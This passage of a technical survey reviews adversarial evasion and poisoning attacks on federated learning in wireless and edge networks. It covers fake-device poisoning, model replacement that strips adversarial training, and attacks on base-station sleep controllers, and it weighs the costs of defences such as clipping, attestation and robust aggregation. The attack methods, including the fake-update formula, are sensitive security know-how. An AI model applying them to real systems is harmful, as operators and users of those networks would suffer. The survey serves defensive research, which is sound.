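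The drones were idling in an office, 3 to 7 metres from the receiver. Because Gazit and colleagues adjusted the transmitter so that the perturbation arrived at the planned strength, the results are weak evidence of the attack's range. They report similar results for other drones, but in the tests on recordings, two of the five detectors still recognised the Mavic Pro with an average precision of 0.90 or more.

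Researchers have also attacked radio fingerprinting, which identifies a transmitter by small imperfections in its hardware. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) covers universal perturbations and real-time attacks, using a software-defined receiver and ten commercial LoRa transmitters, a low-power type common in sensors.

A perturbation can also disrupt communication on the same channel. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) describes an attack meant to stop classifiers from inferring people's movements from the way their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. At an SNR of 5 dB, two existing types of perturbation needed so much power to reduce the classifier to guessing that the estimated data rate fell almost to zero. An attack at that power effectively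 jams the link, and the link's users would notice.

### Attacks between personalised models

Devices in a federated network can end up with different models. In FedEM, a personalised method, the devices jointly train several component models, and each device combines them into a kind of ensemble using its own mixing weights. Every device receives all the components, so an attacker who controls one device lacks only the victim's mixing weights.

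The table shows CIFAR-10 results from Kim, Madaan and colleagues, who used three components. The last two columns give accuracy on inputs the attacker perturbed using its own model.

| Training method | Clean inputs | Attacked by a participant | Attacked by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| Each device alone | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Federated averaging with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 77% |
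| FedEM with adversarial training (pFedDef) | 66% | 48% | 62% |
| Each device alone with adversarial training | 30% | 28% | 28% |

Perturbations transferred poorly between devices that had trained alone, but their models already misclassified most clean images. Models trained with FedEM lost 17 percentage points of clean accuracy and still misclassified most attacked images. An attacker could improve transfer by averaging perturbations from several compromised devices with different data.

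In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tried to explain transfer mathematically. Their victim trains with FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that lets local models differ but penalises their distance from the shared model. They derived an upper limit on the difference between the attacker's and the victim's loss on the same perturbed input. This limit grows with the difference between the two devices' class distributions.

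If the limit on the difference between the two models is small, the victim's model should also perform badly on an input that fools the attacker's. A large limit doesn't guarantee that the attack will fail, because the actual difference can be far below it, so devices with unusual data can't rely on this result for protection. The attacker needs only one device, however many others take part in the training, and it may have withdrawn that device from the training.

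### Adversarial training and its costs

In adversarial training, devices perturb some of their own examples and look for parameters $\theta$ that minimise the loss under the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here $L$ is the loss on an input $x$ with the correct label $y$, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation. The inner problem is to find the attacker's perturbation, and devices usually approximate the solution with PGD.

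In the table above, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of federated averaging by 13 points. It gave almost complete protection against outsiders, but a participant's attack still reduced accuracy to 30%, because the participant calculates its perturbations on the hardened model. Adversarial training gave no protection against participants on news articles.

Kim, Madaan and colleagues proposed pFedDef, which combines adversarial training with FedEM. When participants attacked, it classified 48% of images correctly, compared with 30% for ordinary federated adversarial training, which they emphasise as a 60% relative improvement. However, it classified 14 percentage points fewer clean images correctly. By these figures, pFedDef makes fewer mistakes overall only if participants attack more than about 44% of all inputs. An operator might still choose it if errors caused by an attacker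 are much more harmful than ordinary ones.

Adversarial training is also computationally demanding for small devices. Ten PGD steps take about as much computation as ten ordinary training steps on the same example. If a device perturbs half its examples and recalculates the perturbations each time, it does six times the usual work. pFedDef reduces this work by recalculating only every few rounds, and has powerful devices produce extra perturbed examples on behalf of weaker ones with similar data. Kairouz and colleagues point out that adversarial training can also require many passes over the data, while a phone that rarely takes part may use each example only a few times.

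*Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* reports that adding adversarial training directly to federated learning seriously reduces clean accuracy, especially when data are heterogeneous (non-IID). Uneven computing power also reduces robustness. Kim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, compared a network in which all 40 devices produced perturbed examples with one in which only 15 did, keeping the total number of examples about the same. With only 15 devices producing them, accuracy on attacked inputs was 14% lower under trimmed-mean aggregation and 20% lower under median aggregation.

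### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training protects best against the type of attack used in training, whereas randomised smoothing does not assume a particular type. For smoothing, the operator trains the classifier on the original signals and on copies with added Gaussian noise. At test time, the classifier labels many noisy copies of each received signal and outputs the most common label.

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues tested the training step on their modulation classifier. Adding weak noise, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.001 or 0.005, raised accuracy at every PNR. They attribute this to the extra training data, since the network has more parameters than training examples. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the classifier was more accurate under strong perturbations but less accurate under weak ones.

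The vote used 20 noisy copies of each signal and a statistical test at 95% confidence, which required at least 15 copies to receive the same label. In one example, an attacker had perturbed a QAM64 signal to look like QAM16. The classifier labelled 14 copies QAM64 and six QAM16, so it gave no answer even though the majority was right. In the other example, all 20 copies received the correct label. Two examples don't establish how often the classifier would refuse to answer on clean signals.

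The test shows only that the winning label would probably also win with more copies. A certificate against attack needs a further step. In the standard theory, no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winning label, where $p$ is a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy receives that label, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A vote of 20 to 0 shows with 95% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.86, which gives an $R$ of about $1.08\sigma$.

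That is very short for a radio signal. Over 256 numbers, the added noise has a typical length of $16\sigma$, so the certificate covers only perturbations with less than 0.5% of that noise's power. If the added noise is no stronger than the receiver's own noise, the highest PNR the certificate covers is about −23 dB or lower. A unanimous vote of 1,000 copies would raise this limit by only about 8 dB and require the device to run the classifier 1,000 times per signal.

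### Cleaning or rejecting suspicious signals

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and removes the perturbation first. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, train a second network on mixtures

$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\varepsilon$$

of a clean signal $x$ and random noise $\varepsilon$, so that it learns to predict $x$. A received signal then passes through this network once, at a value of $t$ that the operator has chosen in advance. A low value removes more of the perturbation but damages clean signals, and a high value leaves strong perturbations partly in place.

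In tests on 24 modulation types at an SNR of 10 dB, the method correctly classified 10.2% more clean signals than adversarial training did, and at least 20.6% more signals perturbed with PGD, the attack used in that training. Against other attacks at higher strengths, the advantage was at least 39.7%. These are relative gains, so a 20.6% gain would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 60%.

The denoiser is large for a small device. Its six transformer layers would normally have about 4.7 million parameters, compared with roughly 80,000 in the classifier it protects. If every device in a federated network ran the denoiser, a compromised device would have copies of both models and could calculate perturbations that pass through both.

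A classifier can also refuse to label a suspicious signal. In *Countermeasures against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues use neural rejection, which rejects inputs that don't fit any class well. They strengthen it with softened training labels and added noise. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) applies neural rejection to universal perturbations. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (2019) proposes two statistical tests to detect adversarial examples, one based on properties of the radio signal and the other on the classifier's output probabilities.

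A receiver could also look for extra power. A perturbation at a PNR of 0 dB doubles the apparent noise, a rise of 3 dB that a receiver with a steady noise level might notice. At −10 dB the rise is only 0.4 dB, which ordinary changes in noise could easily hide. A stricter threshold would catch more attacks but also reject more clean signals, probably those from poor receivers first.

### Poisoning that makes evasion easier

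An attacker can weaken a model during training and exploit the weakness later. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) poisons the training data so that the model performs normally in training and validation but becomes very sensitive to small perturbations, and even to natural noise. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) poisons data to defeat adversarial training. Models trained with two versions of that defence classified only about 1.7% and 0.7% of attacked inputs correctly, while their clean accuracy remained about 56%. This work didn't involve federated training.

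Kim, Li and colleagues tested the idea in a federated network that used adversarial training. One compromised device used the model replacement attack described earlier to swap the shared model for an unhardened one in a single round. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked inputs fell from 42.7% to 0.4%. Accuracy on clean inputs rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, so an operator who measured only that would have seen an improvement.

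The poisoning removed a defence that the honest devices had built through adversarial training. A model without adversarial training scored 0.6% on attacked inputs, so the same poisoning would gain the attacker almost nothing against it.

Even if the shared model has been hardened, a few compromised devices can quickly remove its robustness by training it among themselves for ten rounds, first on perturbed images labeled with the model's own wrong predictions, then on clean images. The model's accuracy on clean images falls if very few devices contribute data.

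A single replacement attempt had almost no effect under a trimmed mean or the median. Kim, Li and colleagues therefore had several devices push the model towards the unhardened version over 20 rounds. The table shows the resulting CIFAR-10 accuracy on attacked inputs. The hybrid rule uses the median for the five layers that differ most between the hardened and unhardened models, and a trimmed mean for the other 16.

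| Compromised devices (of 40) | Values dropped at each end | Trimmed mean | Hybrid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 12.0% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 8 | 12.1% | 23.7% |

In every row, the compromised devices outnumber the values that the trimmed mean drops at each end, so there are more attackers than the rule can tolerate. The median lost little robustness until more than half the devices were compromised. Clean accuracy stayed between 78% and 83% throughout these tests, so an operator who relies on adversarial training should also measure the shared model's accuracy on perturbed inputs during training.

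## How serious the threat is in deployed edge systems, and what defences cost

Most of the experiments described so far gave the attacker 10% to 50% of the devices. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that no attacker could control such a share of a large deployment, and that simple defences are enough against the smaller share an attacker could control. Two of the four authors work at Google.

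### The case that large deployments are safe

Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. At the $25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume, buying them would cost about $6 billion. The attacker could rent infected phones instead, but would have to hide the malicious code from security software and keep it compatible with an app that changes often. An attacker with those skills could use the same phones for bank fraud or ransomware.

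Estimates based on surveys and discussions among specialists, not on counts of infected phones, put the realistic limit at 0.01% of devices for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device, and 0.1% for data poisoning, which requires only access to its data. For Gboard, 0.01% is still 100,000 phones.

The table shows the accuracy they report under plain averaging when the attacker tries to cause general damage.

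| Data | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction, but its results section gives losses for handwriting of about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning. With norm clipping, a trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, every attack within the assumed limits caused a loss of at most 1 point. The loss stayed below 1 point in most settings even with 1% of devices compromised. Capping the amount of data each device may use also made data poisoning nearly harmless, with almost no overhead.

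The result for plain averaging depends on measuring accuracy as the best the model reached in any round, rather than its accuracy at the end of training. In the handwriting test, the server picked 50 of 34,000 devices in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of devices are compromised, a round includes an attacker about 0.5% of the time, so the first attacker arrives after about 200 rounds on average, and at least one arrives during training about 92% of the time. That attacker multiplies its update by a number as large as $10^{20}$, which permanently ruins the model. The reported accuracy is then that of the best model before the attack. An operator could recover that model by saving and testing a copy every round, but an operator who kept only the last model would usually have a useless one.

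The argument also doesn't cover backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves note that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite the best defences. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that one device in one round can be enough to insert one under plain averaging. The saved copies wouldn't help an operator who didn't notice the backdoor.

### How often a round includes an attacker

If a share $m$ of a large population is compromised and the server picks $n$ devices at random, the chance that a round includes at least one attacker is

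$$1 - (1-m)^n.$$

The table applies this to a billion phones and compares the result with a network of ten sensors, one of them compromised.

| Network | Devices per round | Chance that a round includes an attacker | Chance over 500 rounds | Share of the round held by one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A billion phones, 0.01% compromised | 50 | 0.5% | 92% | 2% |
| A billion phones, 0.01% compromised | 5,000 | 39% | Nearly 100% | 0.02% |
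| Ten sensors, one compromised | 3 | 30% | Nearly 100% | 33% |
| Ten sensors, one compromised | 10 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Under plain averaging, one attacker can ruin the model, so selecting more devices per round increases the risk by making it more likely that one of them is malicious. Clipping limits the size of each update, so an attacker's influence depends on its share of the round. One phone among 5,000 then has almost no influence, but one sensor among ten has a tenth of the total weight and can push the model in the same direction every round.

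Shejwalkar and colleagues found that attacks became effective against clipping when 10% of devices were compromised. In a sensor network of ten or fewer devices, one compromised device is enough to reach that level, so their reassuring findings don't apply to networks that small.

The only small federations they discuss are made up of organisations such as banks and hospitals, with up to 100 participants. They consider model poisoning impractical there because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. In their simulations of 50 such organisations, poisoned data from a small share of customers had no effect even under plain averaging. Ten roadside sensors would form a similarly small federation but lack these protections, because a thief can open the box and the software may go unchecked for years.

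### Fake devices

An attacker who can register new devices doesn't need to break into existing ones. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) answers the sceptical argument with an attack that uses only fake devices. An attacker can run many of them on one computer as Android emulators. The fake devices have no training data and no information except the models the server sends them.

The attacker picks a base model $w'$ with random parameters, which is about as accurate as guessing. In every round, each fake device sends

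$$g = \lambda\,(w' - w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the current shared model and $\lambda$ is a large number, by default a million. Every fake update therefore points from the current model towards the same useless one, and the effects accumulate from round to round. Two simpler attacks, which sent random noise or reversed the last change to the model, did little against robust rules, probably because their direction kept changing.

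In the simulations, 1,000 genuine devices trained alongside the fakes. With ten fakes, a model trained by plain averaging did no better than guessing. With a trimmed mean, 100 fakes lowered accuracy on shopping records by 32% and 250 fakes lowered it by 49%. The simpler attacks lowered it by at most 4% with 100 fakes.

The server knew the exact number of fakes, which favoured the trimmed mean, and dropped that many values at each end. But suppose all 100 fake values for a parameter are extremely low. The server drops them along with the 100 highest honest values. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the average of the remaining 900 is about 0.2 standard deviations too low. With 250 fakes, the error is about 0.4. The attacker thus introduces a steady bias in every parameter even though the server discards all the fake values.

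Picking fewer devices per round didn't help, because the share of fake devices in each round stayed the same. Combining clipping with the trimmed mean helped somewhat. On images of clothing, the best accuracy under attack was 68%, compared with 85% without an attack or clipping. A stricter clipping limit weakened the attack further, but it also cut honest updates so much that the model learned less.

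Shejwalkar and colleagues, including Houmansadr, had excluded this attack by assuming that the operator already keeps fake accounts out, so the disagreement is mostly about which systems do. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) write that Gboard and Siri have such protection, but that applications built on third-party software may not. They place connected cameras and Wi-Fi routers between these two cases, because an attacker can buy access to infected ones from criminals who run botnets. Their proposed attacker compromises a few real devices, trains a generative model on their data, and uses its output to make many fake devices more convincing.

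### Authentication, attestation and false data

Authentication establishes which device is sending an update. In the intrusion detection system described in *SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026), a central authority registers each device under a unique identity. The device and server then agree on a session key and use it to authenticate each other's messages. This stops an outsider from joining under an invented name, but malware on a registered device can use that device's keys.

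Remote attestation also checks the software. A protected chip in the device measures the loaded code and signs the result together with a fresh random number from the server, which prevents replay of an old answer. The server compares the measurement with the approved version. An emulator fails because it has no chip with a manufacturer-certified key. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite Android's SafetyNet, which Google has since replaced with Play Integrity, as one service an attacker would have to evade.

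Attestation raises the price of a fake device from almost nothing to the price of a real one. In a network of 1,000 devices with open registration, an attacker could add 100 phones at $25 each for $2,500. Adding the same proportion to a network of a billion phones would cost $2.5 billion. Closed registration, in which the operator enrols only devices it has installed itself, protects a small network better.

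Even perfect attestation can't verify that the training data are accurate. Data poisoning leaves the training program untouched, so a device passes every check even if its labels have been flipped, its camera is filming doctored pictures, or its uncompromised radio receiver is recording training signals sent by an attacker. Attestation can also miss an attack that takes control of approved software after it has been measured, and many cheap sensors lack the protected hardware.

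### Intrusion detection for connected devices

An intrusion detector learns to recognise malicious network traffic. Federated training lets household and industrial devices build one together without sharing their traffic records. But some of those devices may already be infected, and whoever controls them benefits if the detector learns to treat their traffic as harmless. The Mirai malware, for example, took over large numbers of connected devices in 2016.

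Soomro and colleagues tested SecureDyn-FL on traffic from nine commercial devices that researchers had infected with Mirai and a similar program, BASHLITE. They divided the training data among 20 simulated devices, all of which took part in each of 50 rounds. In SecureDyn-FL, a trusted auditor groups the updates into clusters and measures each one's distance from the centre of its cluster, relative to the cluster's spread. It also tracks how much this distance changes between rounds, then accepts, down-weights or rejects the update.

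The table shows accuracy in the more realistic of two heterogeneous tests, where half the devices held only benign traffic and half held only malicious traffic. FL-Defender is an earlier method that compares changes in the last layer of the neural network.

| Defence | No attack | Malicious traffic labelled benign | Benign traffic labelled malicious | Scaled-up updates | Identical harmful updates |
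|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.9% | 92.6% | 98.6% | 46.4% | 46.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 97.5% | 53.1% | 46.4% | 46.0% | 72.5% |
| FLTrust | 98.5% | 75.1% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 98.6% |
| FL-Defender | 98.0% | 53.1% | 46.4% | 96.6% | 51.6% |
| SecureDyn-FL | 98.4% | 98.1% | 96.0% | 98.2% | 99.0% |

About 53% of the traffic is benign, so a detector that classifies everything as benign scores about 53%, and one that classifies everything as malicious about 47%. Many of the entries are close to one of these values. When malicious traffic was relabelled, the trimmed mean and FL-Defender produced detectors that never raised an alarm, while plain averaging still worked fairly well. The way the data was divided probably explains this. Half the honest devices never see malicious traffic, so once a few others relabel theirs, the devices that can train the model to recognise it are a minority,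 and a robust rule discards their updates as outliers.

SecureDyn-FL did well in every column of the table, but the tests excluded attackers who collude or adapt to the defence, even though Soomro and colleagues present the method as a defence against adaptive attacks. Its accuracy was 0.6 points higher under one attack than under none, so small differences in the table mean little. Soomro and colleagues also claim that it learns faster than four earlier intrusion detectors, but they drew the learning curves for those detectors from published final accuracies instead of running them.

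Ordinary differences between devices can do as much harm as an attacker. In *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, Villegas-Ch (2026) trained and tested a detector on 71,980 behaviour records from industrial, household and medical devices, with 22,698 of them used for evaluation. The detector caught 99.3% of anomalies when trained centrally, but with federated averaging and no attacker it caught only 53.0% overall and 29.0% on medical devices.

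The federated detector still separated anomalies from normal behaviour well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.995. This means a randomly chosen anomaly scored higher than a randomly chosen normal record 99.5% of the time. But the scores had apparently shifted, so many anomalies fell below the alarm threshold. Resetting the threshold might recover much of the loss, but it wouldn't repair a detector that an attacker had trained to rank malicious traffic as normal. An operator whose federated detector misses half of all anomalies should therefore check its calibration before looking for an attacker.

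### Switching base stations off to save energy

A poisoned model can do more immediate harm when it controls the network. *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simulated one large base station that is always on and 20 small ones that can sleep when traffic is low. Four of the seven authors work at Ericsson, which makes base stations.

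Each small station can stay active, sleep at 50% of normal energy use, or sleep deeply at 15%, which takes longer to wake from. It learns which to choose by reinforcement learning, trying actions and recording a reward that rises with the amount of data delivered and falls with lost packets and energy use. It uses a small neural network to estimate the long-term reward of each action, and the large station averages the 20 networks. If poisoning raises the estimated reward for sleeping at busy times, stations sleep while people are using them.

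Three compromised stations out of 20 had the following effects.

| Attack | Loss of throughput | Loss of energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing some rewards in the training data | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| Generating fake parameters that resemble honest ones | 36.5% | 28.7% |
| Training for the worst result while staying close to the shared model | 69.3% | 79.5% |

The most harmful attack is the simpler of the two that falsify the model. The compromised station reverses its training goal and adds a penalty for moving away from the shared model, which takes almost no extra computation. The data poisoning changed only about 5% of the records, so a less cautious attacker could do more harm this way than the table shows.

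The best defence in these tests lets each station decide whether to learn from the shared model. A station keeps its own model and a copy of the shared one, and compares the actions they output on local data. If the actions differ too much, the station stops learning from the shared model and only transfers knowledge from its own model to the copy, which it then uploads. Otherwise it learns from both the shared model and its own experience. This defence restored energy efficiency to at least 94% of normal under both attacks that falsify the model.

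Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how often an attack can make an honest station choose the wrong action. Their proof assumes that the station's own data are always enough to find the best action. A station with such data hardly needs the others, an objection Raynal and Troncoso raise against such checks in general. Newly installed stations would benefit most from shared training, but they have the least experience to check it against.

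Krum did worst, restoring at most about 75% of normal throughput under the most harmful attack. But the version tested differs from the original, so the result is weak evidence about Krum itself. According to the paper's formulas, this version compares only how far each station's model has moved from the shared one, so two models that have moved equally far in opposite directions count as identical.

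### Open radio access networks and systems in service

Base stations have traditionally been closed systems from a single supplier. An open radio access network (O-RAN) uses standard interfaces, so an operator can combine equipment from several suppliers and run third-party applications, including machine-learning models, on the controllers that manage the stations. Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G*, conclude that this openness gives attackers more points of entry, but that the modular design lets operators isolate and patch a faulty component faster. They cite an industry forecast of about 1.3 million open base stations by the end of the decade.

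Third-party applications weaken one of the sceptics' assumptions. Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that an insider at an app's developer could reach a large share of devices, but they expect that insider to control the server as well, which would make poisoning unnecessary. In an open network, different companies can supply the application and operate the server. If an application trained models at many stations, one malicious update from its supplier could compromise them all. Attestation wouldn't detect this, because the stations would be running the approved version.

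The federated systems that these studies describe as deployed aren't of this kind. Besides Gboard and Siri, Shejwalkar and colleagues list the Chinese bank WeBank, which used federated learning to predict credit risk. Cao and Gong add MELLODDY, a drug discovery project shared by pharmaceutical companies. The intrusion detector and the sleep controller have been tested only in simulation.

No attack on the training of a deployed federated system appears to be publicly documented. Wan and colleagues knew of no widely reported case against a wireless system in 2023, and researchers created the attackers in all the later experiments described here. Attacks may have gone unreported, because a modest one is hard to notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that if poisoning held a model at around 80% accuracy, its operator might never learn that it could have reached 85%.

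### What the defences cost

The table compares the costs of the main defences. The accuracy figures for the first six come from Shejwalkar and colleagues, who trained CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 devices with heterogeneous data. The others come from different tests, so only large differences between the two groups are meaningful. The last defence protects against evasion and the rest against poisoning.

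| Defence | Computation | Extra bandwidth | Accuracy lost without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | One pass over the updates | None | None |
| Trimmed mean | Sorting the values of each parameter | None | None |
| Multi-Krum | Comparing every pair of updates | None | 0.4 points |
| Median | Finding the middle value of each parameter | None | 2.4 points |
| Bulyan | Comparing every pair of updates | None | 5.5 points |
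| Krum | Comparing every pair of updates | None | 39.7 points |
| FLTrust | Server also trains on its clean data | None | About 2 points |
| Proofs of length (ACORN) | Up to 80 seconds per device for 250,000 parameters | About 10% on top of secure aggregation | Depends on the limit, as with clipping |
| SecureDyn-FL | About 0.1 seconds per encryption | Large, from encryption | About 0.5 points |
| Adversarial training | About six times normal training | None | 13 points |

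Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that comparing every pair of updates, as Krum does, takes too much computation when a round includes up to 5,000 devices. For a model with a million parameters, 5,000 devices would require about 12.5 trillion squared differences, 2,500 times as many operations as adding up the updates. A data-centre processor could still finish in seconds, which is short compared with a typical round. With 20 devices there are only 190 pairs, so even a small edge server could handle them. Krum's loss of accuracy is therefore a better reason to avoid it than the computation it requires.

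Encryption is a much heavier burden for small devices. SecureDyn-FL uses a form that lets the server add encrypted numbers without reading them. On a laptop, one encryption with a 2,048-bit key took 0.098 seconds. At that rate, encrypting the sleep controller network's roughly 3,300 parameters one at a time would take more than five minutes, and a model with a million parameters would take 27 hours. Each encrypted number would occupy at least 512 bytes instead of four. A device can reduce the time and space needed by removing unimportant parameters, storing the rest with less precision and packing several into one encrypted number.

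Soomro and colleagues nevertheless report that SecureDyn-FL detects an intrusion after 2.14 seconds on average, compared with 4.82 seconds for plain averaging. At the measured speed, 2.14 seconds is enough for about 22 encryptions, so this delay can't include encrypting a full update one parameter at a time. Their privacy guarantee also requires devices to trust the auditor, which issues the keys and so could read their updates.

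Other defences shift the burden to the devices or the operator's staff. The sleep controller's defence needs no extra bandwidth, but each station has to run two models and sometimes train both. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Resilient Federated Learning in CyberEdge Networks* that averaging first within groups of similar devices makes training more robust but adds communication and another layer to manage. They also note that adaptive weights need extra computation and tuning.

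Official guidance doesn't settle which of these defences are worth their drawbacks. NIST, the US standards agency, describes robust aggregation as a defence against model poisoning in the 2025 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but warns that determined attackers can get around it. It also says that clipping and differential privacy give only partial protection and usually reduce accuracy. The 3GPP mobile network standards let analytics functions in the 5G core train models together, and provide for checking that each one is authorised to join. Like device registration, that check controls who may take part but can't verify that a participant's data are sound.

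In a large phone network that uses attestation, clipping updates and capping each device's data add little enough overhead to be default defences against general damage to the model. A small sensor network has few enough updates to compare every pair, but one compromised device has far more influence there, so the operator should prioritise closed registration and a small set of trusted test data.
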